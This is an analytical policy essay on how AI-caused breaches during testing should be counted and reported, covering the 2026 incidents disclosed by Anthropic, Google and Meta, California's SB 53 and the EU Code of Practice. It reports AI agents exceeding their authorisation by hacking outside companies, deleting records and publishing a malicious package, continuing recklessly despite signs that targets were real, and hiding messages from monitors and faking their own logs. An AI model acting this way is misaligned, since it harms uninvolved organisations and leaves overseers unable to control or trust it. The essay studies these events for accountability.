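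In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

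Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Meta disclosed on August 5 that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another organisation during a test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation, "a misconfiguration by Irregular". The News repeats a report by The Information that the model had also altered the victim's internal systems.

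Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May. Irregular told Google in late July, but the public didn't find out until the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. In one case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target, and the model guessed a password, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. In the other two, it found credentials in public online repositories. Google said that the model stopped each time and that the three companies had been told.

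Reports differ on why Google stayed silent. Google saw no need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, citing the Guardian, gives the reason that the models had done the companies no damage. Either reason would do little to excuse an exceedance under the EPA's rule, which depends on what caused the exceedance and whether anyone could have prevented it.

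Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the later disclosures to the issue that its first customer made public on July 30, and traces that issue to a single test scenario. Irregular had picked a fictional company name without noticing that it matched a real domain. The match directly explains the Opus 4.7 break-in and one of Google's, but not the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets, which Anthropic says came from different scenarios. The Anthropic incidents all involved an internet connection that should have been closed.

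### How five excuses fare under the tests

An event needs an excuse only if the limit covers it. If a 2% cap on answers to restricted questions applies only to the version that customers use, a test with the filters off doesn't count toward it, so the developer needs no excuse. A ban on breaking into other people's servers should cover every version, including one under test.

| Excuse | Clear causal link | Beyond reasonable control | Natural, or unlikely to recur |
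|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off for a test | Often | No | No |
| Misconfigured test environment | Only partly | No | No |
| Attack by an outsider | If the logs show it | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Emergency | Depends on the event | Sometimes | Often |
| A competitor's release | No | No | No |

Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three of the incidents it first disclosed, and that the filters on its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two. There is therefore a fair causal link between the missing filters and the harm. But Anthropic removed the filters deliberately, as it routinely does to measure what a model can do. In a letter about Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's "governance for authorizing reduced safety guardrails during model evaluation". Removing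 safeguards is within a developer's control because someone there has to authorise it.

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the misconfigured test environments had been sealed, which would make the open connection a "but for" cause. In July the company went further and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It withdrew that account after a longer investigation, and now finds that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing.

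The new account rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its transcript and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that simulation results may not carry over to real systems. Still, if the rate depends that much on the model, the open connection is only part of the cause. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in AISI's test, where, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

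The excuse fails the second test because Anthropic itself lists checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, such as validating every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular, the contractor, stressed that the break-ins were not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", but an unsophisticated failure is usually easier to prevent. Blaming the contractor doesn't excuse the incidents either, because a developer chooses its testers and can inspect their work.

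In July, it was unclear whether the failure was likely to recur. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Seven weeks later, Meta and Google had disclosed break-ins from tests by the same company, Irregular. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it runs at least thousands of them before a typical release. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000. At that rate, ten releases with 5,000 runs each would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one more incident.

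**An attack by an outsider** is the nearest equivalent to smoke from somebody else's fire. In April 2026, a small group of unauthorised users reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they got in through a contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating.

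A company with a valuable model should expect people to try to steal or misuse it, so an attack alone can't excuse an exceedance. The developer would have to show that it had the security its framework promised and that the attackers still got through in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. The excuse fails if the attackers used a contractor's stolen password and there was no second check. If they used an unknown flaw in fully updated software, the excuse might succeed once, but not again for the same flaw after the developer had had time to fix it.

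Suppose an earthquake cuts the power to a developer's monitoring centre, and staff miss a 30-minute deadline for responding to an alert. The earthquake is natural and plainly caused the delay, so it excuses the late response. But if the developer's agents were running in another city, it doesn't excuse what they did in the meantime, because the developer could have designed them to stop whenever monitoring failed.

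The EU's Code of Practice similarly allows some late reporting. Its deadlines for reporting serious incidents apply "save in exceptional circumstances", a phrase it does not define. A developer in such circumstances may report late but must still report the incident.

In an emergency, a developer may break a rule on purpose. For example, it might give a hospital under cyberattack a model that the developer's own safety group hasn't yet approved. That may be the right decision, but the developer made it knowingly, so an honest record would list it as a breach and include the justification.

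### Clauses for when a rival moves first

The excuse that developers have written into their frameworks, a competitor's release, fails all three tests. Such a release doesn't force anyone to weaken a safeguard, the developer still decides whether to do so, and in a competitive industry there will always be another release.

OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025 in response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". In it, OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements". It must first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed", and it must also meet the conditions on publicity, overall risk and staying more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model inconvenience its users and prevent less harm.

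The clause drew criticism that same month (Fortune, 2025). Its main weakness is that it lets the least careful company set the minimum for OpenAI's safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases a similar model whose filters block 80%. OpenAI could drop to 85% and still be more protective than the rival, although 15 times as many dangerous requests would get through. It would have to argue that, because attackers could already use the rival's model, the overall risk had not meaningfully risen. If the rival later fell to 60%, OpenAI could make the same argument again.

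A record of breaches should show the date of each adjustment, because a release that came before OpenAI's public acknowledgement would still be a breach. Even an earlier adjustment might not excuse a release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the company's framework under SB 53, states that OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce it, and this statement includes no exception for what rivals do.

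In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a more basic commitment, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone loses its position while the others carry on. Anthropic's later support for "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development" is consistent with this, because a coordinated slowdown would hold back its rivals too.

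The objection is that the new condition removes the duty to pause when a rival is close behind, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The condition also makes a breach much harder to prove. Under the old pledge, an outsider had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Now the outsider also needs to know how far ahead Anthropic was, which depends on models that its competitors haven't released.

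### Whether test events should count

The best argument for leaving test events out of the breach count is the comparison with prescribed fires. Land managers accept some smoke now to avoid a much larger fire later, and air regulators can excuse that smoke. A cybersecurity test likewise takes a small risk to find out what a model can do before millions of people have it. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. If every accident counted as a breach, developers might run more cautious tests and learn less.

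Counting breaches could also penalize the companies that search hardest for them. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing old transcripts without being asked, and a competitor that did not review its own would have reported none.

One argument for counting these incidents is that they affected organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test. Mythos 5 took a real security company's credentials and used them to get into its systems, and Opus 4.7 deleted a real organisation's records. Smoke from a prescribed fire may be excused, but burning down a neighbour's barn is not excused if the fire escapes. The same goes for a test that reaches an outside organisation's server. SB 53 exempts some behaviour in evaluations from its reporting duty, but that exemption is easier to defend when the behaviour stays inside the evaluation.

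Test events also provide evidence about the model. Google's defence was that Gemini stopped in all three cases, but three stops out of three are compatible with a model that continues up to 63% of the time, by the exact 95% bound. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it continued the attack in most reruns from earlier points in the transcript. Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky. If developers could exclude such events as accidents of testing, nobody would have a reason to do these reruns.

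On balance, a failed test should count as a breach once it affects someone outside the test. The developer should record attempts that stay inside a sealed environment as test results, since such attempts are what the test is for. Developers can still run realistic tests under this rule, because they can avoid a breach by checking the network before they start. Some may worry that the rule punishes the developers who look hardest for problems. Reducing the penalty would address this better than excusing the breach, and the penalty could be much lower for a company that finds and discloses its own incident.

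### Excluding an event without hiding it

A regulator can also leave an event out of the compliance count but keep it in the public record. The EPA limits its exclusions in this way. It says qualifying data may be removed from the data sets behind "certain regulatory determinations", though people still breathed the smoke on the excluded days.

Suppose a developer's rules allow its models at most two unauthorised actions against outside systems in a year, and four occur:

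| Month | Event | Developer's claim | Result under the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent breaks into a company through an open test network | Misconfiguration | Counts |
| May | Same gap, another company | Misconfiguration | Counts |
| August | Flood disables monitoring; an agent posts on a public website in the two minutes before an automatic shutdown | Natural disaster | Excluded |
| November | Customer's agent deletes another firm's files | None | Counts |

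If the developer judged its own claims, it would report one event and be within the limit, but under the tests three events count and it is in breach. The public record would list all four events, with the reason for the exclusion and the name of whoever accepted it. A reader could then object that the developer should have moved its monitoring out of a flood plain.

The record matters most when the first explanation turns out to be wrong. A regulator ruling on Anthropic's incidents on July 31 might have excluded all three as operational failures. Anthropic's own findings soon undercut that explanation, and a regulator could correct such a ruling only if the events were still on file. Exclusions should therefore be provisional for some months, and the developer should have to report any new evidence about the cause.

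Outside databases can preserve part of this history. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's public monitor, records the break-ins and attributes them to the misconfigured test environments. But these databases depend on what companies disclose or journalists discover. Google considered that its break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and they appeared in no public count for about four months.

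## Who must be told of a breach, and how soon

AI developers must report some incidents to governments, mostly after serious harm. California requires companies to disclose data breaches by hackers, but as KQED noted in July, no comparable rule requires an AI developer to disclose that its model hacked into a system.

### Reporting duties in four jurisdictions

California and the EU have the most detailed reporting duties now in force. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the full text of California's SB 53. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, sets a general duty for the most advanced general-purpose models. Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives signatories exact deadlines.

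| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU Code, Commitment 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident, in four classes |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, then updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
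| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| Contents | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, evidence of its role, response and recommendations; later also root cause and related patterns |
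| What becomes public | Anonymised, combined figures once a year from 2027 | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |

The Code's first deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
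| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These periods run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm. A cyberattack has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because the attack may still be spreading. California puts more weight on danger to life. SB 53 gives the developer 24 hours to alert an authority if a model has caused one death and may soon cause another.

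*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, says New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but takes effect only on January 1, 2027, so it did not cover the incidents of summer 2026. CalMatters reported at the end of 2025 that New York planned to rewrite most of the act to match California's language. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the New York and Illinois laws as stronger than SB 53. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission has drafted guidance on it.

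California requires much less follow-up than the EU. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one but doesn't have to. Under the EU's Code, the developer keeps sending updates until it has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to reduce the related risks. It must then explain the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguard that failed.

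Californians won't be able to read the reports because SB 53 exempts the documents from public records requests. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, but CalMatters adds that companies' trade secrecy claims may lead to redactions even then. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. If Cal OES reviews only one or two incidents in a year, readers may learn little from its anonymised annual report beyond that number.

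Neither California's list of required report contents nor the Code's includes the date the developer became aware of the incident. Both deadlines run from that date, so a regulator can't tell from the required contents alone whether a report was on time.

### The Hugging Face attack under SB 53

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four limbs, and an event has to meet only one of them.

| Limb | What happened in July | Met? |
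|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Agents downloaded private code, and nobody reported an injury | No |
| 2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Autonomous cyberattack, but far below the required scale | No |
| 3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody reported an injury | No |
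| 4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents hid messages and falsified logs during a hacking test | Disputable |

The attack fails the second part of the test only because it did too little damage. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, two of which fit the attack well: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. A similar attack that caused $1.1 billion in property damage would have been reportable.

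The fourth limb requires no death, injury or damage, so it is the only one that can alert the state before anyone is hurt. There is some evidence of deception. Mission Local, citing METR's investigation, reports that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI could reply that many agents were worried about the test's scorer, and that misleading a scorer is different from subverting the company's controls.

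The exclusion for evaluations applies only to this clause, and it covers deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion would apply if OpenAI had built a test to find out whether a model would lie to its monitors, and the model had lied. ExploitGym tested hacking ability and didn't require a model to falsify its logs, so on the ordinary meaning of the words, the exclusion doesn't cover what the agents did to hide their activity.

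The remaining condition is materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents able to break into a company's servers without direction arguably make a billion-dollar attack more likely, but a break-in at a site for sharing AI models is arguably still a long way from such an attack. The statute doesn't define "materially", and the developer judges this first because it decides whether to file a report.

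At the hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, gave the state's view that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The attack caused no deaths, injuries or enormous losses, which explains why the state found that it did not meet the first three limbs. In Mission Local's quotes, neither Snow nor the office's spokesperson mentioned the exclusion for evaluations, so it is unclear whether the exclusion played any part. The office could have rejected the fourth limb without it, by finding that the attack did not show enough added catastrophic risk.

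The hearing also took place 16 days before METR published its findings about the agents' behaviour. Those findings strengthen the case under the fourth limb, and the office would have good reason to reconsider it.

Which limb applies matters because the fourth could have started the reporting period much earlier. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' messages and some disallowed internet access in late May. If that had qualified as a critical safety incident, a report would have been due by mid-June at the latest, more than three weeks before an agent found the Hugging Face credentials. The case for catastrophic risk was weaker in May, though, because the agents had not yet attacked anyone on that scale.

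State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's reporting thresholds when the law passed.

### The same attack under the EU's Code

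The Code counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is hurt. The agents ran code on 41 server processes belonging to another company, which is a cyberattack on any ordinary reading. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, so an initial report would have been due by July 25. If OpenAI had filed it that day and the incident had remained unresolved, updates would have been due by August 22 and September 19.

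OpenAI seems to have told the Commission in time. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a Commission official who said on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. OpenAI publicly disclosed its incident on July 21. An informal briefing may not have included everything the Code requires in an initial report.

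Commentators disagree on whether OpenAI had to report the incident to the EU. Hennis (2026), writing for a training company, says in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI filed a report the AI Act may not have required. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

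The definition of a serious incident leaves some doubt about whether developers must report cyberattacks. The AI Act's definition, as DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but doesn't mention cybersecurity. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A developer could therefore argue that a cyberattack is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms in the Act. The theft of private code might count as serious harm to property, but an attack in which agents get in and take nothing might not.

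A second doubt is whether the AI Act covers models that are not yet on the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this means the Act doesn't apply to testing. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a sealed test counts as real-world testing when the agents get out by accident.

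GPT-5.6 Sol is the easier of the two models to classify because it is a commercial product. The Code's glossary treats versions with few or no safeguards as the same model, so OpenAI couldn't take Sol outside the Code by switching off its safeguards. The internal research model, which did most of the damage, was never meant for release. But Commitment 9 applies along "the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before a model reaches the market. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act itself may also cover models that a company never releases.

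Territory is less of an obstacle, because the AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Code's five-day deadline applies wherever the victim is. Location matters more for the fundamental-rights class, which covers only obligations under EU law.

The AI Office could not enforce any of this in July because its powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. Constantin adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and had sent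 formal requests for information by October. If the AI Office decides that the research exemption covers such escapes, the Act would not require developers to send it reports on some of the most serious incidents so far.

### Breaches between system cards and incident reports

The public usually learns from the developer's own publications that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the safety framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain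 whether and how they manage the risks.

Incident laws, by contrast, require a report after an event, usually one that has hurt somebody. OpenAI did not have to file an incident report when it designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, because nothing had gone wrong. Several kinds of event, including some clear breaches, fall under neither system.

| Event | Other disclosure | Incident report in California? | Incident report under the EU Code? |
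|---|---|---|---|
| A released model crosses a capability threshold | Transparency report or system card; Model Report to the AI Office | No | No |
| An unreleased model crosses one | Confidential summary to California, normally every three months | No | No |
| A developer releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires | Often none, unless the developer admits it | No | No |
| A required test is overdue | Often none, unless the developer admits it | No | No |
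| A model breaks into another company, and nobody is hurt | None specific to AI in California | Usually not | Probably, within five days |
| A model tries to break in and fails | May require an updated Model Report in the EU | Usually not | Usually not |

The third row resembles a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception or sabotage of safety research. The group said OpenAI's framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed that reading. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI broke its own rules and probably violated SB 53, but it had no incident to report because nobody had been harmed.

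SB 53 forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But the law doesn't require a developer to tell the state when it has broken its framework. The EU's Code goes a little further by requiring signatories to assess their own adherence to their frameworks, although it doesn't treat a lapse as a serious incident.

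Outsiders have a harder time learning about breaches in unreleased models. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. A developer that found a dangerous ability on July 2, just after sending a summary, might not tell the state until October. Its staff could use the model in the meantime, and the public would have no right to see the summary.

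Events that hurt nobody can also go unreported for months. On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic disclosed the incident 83 days later, on October 9. Transluce, a research lab, found what looked like failed attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website on May 28 and June 9. It reported them to Canada on September 28. Transluce said the pattern resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently link the attempts to the company.

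### The late report on Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed this on September 23. The access reportedly took place on June 18, and OpenAI reportedly knew about it in August but told the Australian government only on September 10. If those dates are right, OpenAI told the government 84 days after the access, and Albanese told the public 13 days later.

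Under all four regimes, the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident or learns of its model's role, not from the day of the access, so it depends on when in August OpenAI found out.

| Rule | Deadline if OpenAI learned on August 1 | If it learned on August 31 | Would the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | August 6 | September 5 | Perhaps, if the access was serious enough |
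| EU Code, serious harm to property | August 16 | September 15 | Only if the access caused such harm |
| SB 53 | August 16 | September 15 | Probably not, since nobody reported death, injury or huge losses |
| New York's RAISE Act | August 4 | September 3 | No, because it was not yet in force |

A report on September 10 would have missed the Code's five-day deadline no matter which day in August OpenAI learned of the access. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if OpenAI learned of the access on August 26 or later. A prompt report under these rules would still have gone to the AI Office or California, not Australia. Neither Commitment 9 nor SB 53's reporting section requires a developer to notify the victim, although other laws may.

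The reporting period might have started before August. Suppose a monitoring tool flagged the agent's traffic on June 20 and an engineer closed the alert without investigating. OpenAI could say it became aware of the access in August, when somebody understood the alert. A regulator could answer that the company had grounds for suspicion on June 20, so the Code's five-day report was due on June 25. The Code doesn't specify whether an automated alert counts as awareness, or how senior the person who reads it must be.

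Counting the reporting deadline from discovery is fair to a developer that could not have known of the breach earlier, but it also gives a later deadline to a developer that monitors its agents badly. Regulators could reduce this advantage by requiring every report to state when the event happened, when a person or system first flagged it, and when the company recognised what it was. If two months passed between the flag and the recognition, regulators would have reason to examine the company's monitoring, even if the report arrived on time.

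### Proposals to widen SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defines these as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

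The proposal would remove any doubt about whether SB 53 applies to a model being tested, and OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face attack. The definition would also cover some failed attempts, because it refers to conduct that "could" get past security. However, the sentence calls for monitoring and doesn't mention reports. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect and record an attack like the one in July and still have no duty to tell the state.

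The focus on confidential information also leaves gaps. An agent can do damage without revealing any, for example by deleting a company's records without reading them or by taking its website offline. The Medicare access would qualify only if the agent could have reached something confidential through the statistics portal. The false police tip would not qualify, because anyone can fill in a public form.

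The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for more on August 3, calling for a rule that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had criticised OpenAI's handling of the July attack, welcomed the company's request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended a narrow reporting duty, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The spokesperson was not responding to OpenAI's proposal, which covers far less than every cybersecurity incident.

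The office's concern about volume is reasonable. Fladgate, citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds. An official who spent one hour on each of 20,000 reports would need more than ten years to finish. Important reports could easily get lost among trivial ones.

Developers would file far fewer reports if they had to report only cases in which a model actually enters an outside system without permission. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges at least 80 cyber incidents besides the Hugging Face attack (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*), and an office could read that many reports. Developers could report failed attempts as monthly totals, with details only for the most serious. The state would then see a rise in attempts before one succeeded,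 without having to read a report on each.

Changing the trigger would need new legislation. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats", but the law's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web reported that it was unclear whether any amendment could pass in time. In November, Ziosi said that California still needed, among other things, to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

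## Who checks the count, and what follows from a breach

Reporting deadlines start when a developer recognises an incident, and for most breaches only the developer can do this. The developer usually writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and keeps the count. It also faces the consequences of any breach it finds.

Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions. If an employee reports a possible breach, OpenAI investigates and chooses the remedy. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its decisions to move a model to the next stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so the group may not see all of them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report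 that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

A developer can undercount breaches without anyone lying. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, because crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account appears in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, the watchdog group that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

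Small leniencies at each step can lower the count substantially. Suppose a developer has ten breaches in a year, and at each of the four steps it gives itself the benefit of the doubt and drops a fifth of the remaining cases. It will count 10 × 0.8^4, or about four.

A developer also decides whether a duty to test applies. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible, but users can't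 see which model Deep Think runs on.

Defenders of self-assessment usually argue that developers understand their models best and that fixed government standards would soon be out of date. SB 53 partly reflects this argument. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence, and public bodies check their claims. They find that California still has to strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation.

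### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, and treated it as High for cybersecurity as a precaution. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore state law.

The dispute is about one row of a table in the framework. For models at High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to stop a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its work. The safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy, but the neighbouring column, which explains the risks, includes a warning that "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk.

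OpenAI read the two columns together. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to take a long series of actions without human direction. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said that the model had not shown this ability and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

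The table partly supports OpenAI. Its safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a safeguard arguably has no purpose if its risk is absent. But two other passages favour the Midas Project. The framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make in a Safeguards Report, the document in which it argues that its protections are sufficient. On that basis, OpenAI should have presented the model's limited autonomy in such a report instead of treating it as a reason why no report was needed. The framework also proposes requiring a misalignment report for any model with High capabilities, though only as a "potential response" in its entry on long-range autonomy.

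The Midas Project has the better case on the text alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also found the wording unambiguous. If they are right, OpenAI came close to conceding the breach in its system card. There it said that its monitoring reviewed staff's coding sessions only afterwards, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. OpenAI could still argue that this use was not "large-scale", which the framework does not define, but it described the system that monitored the sessions as large-scale.

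OpenAI's narrower reading depends on judging a model's autonomy, but the company had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on internal experts. In the same document, OpenAI assumed the model had reached High for hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked the required autonomy because it did not yet have evidence of it.

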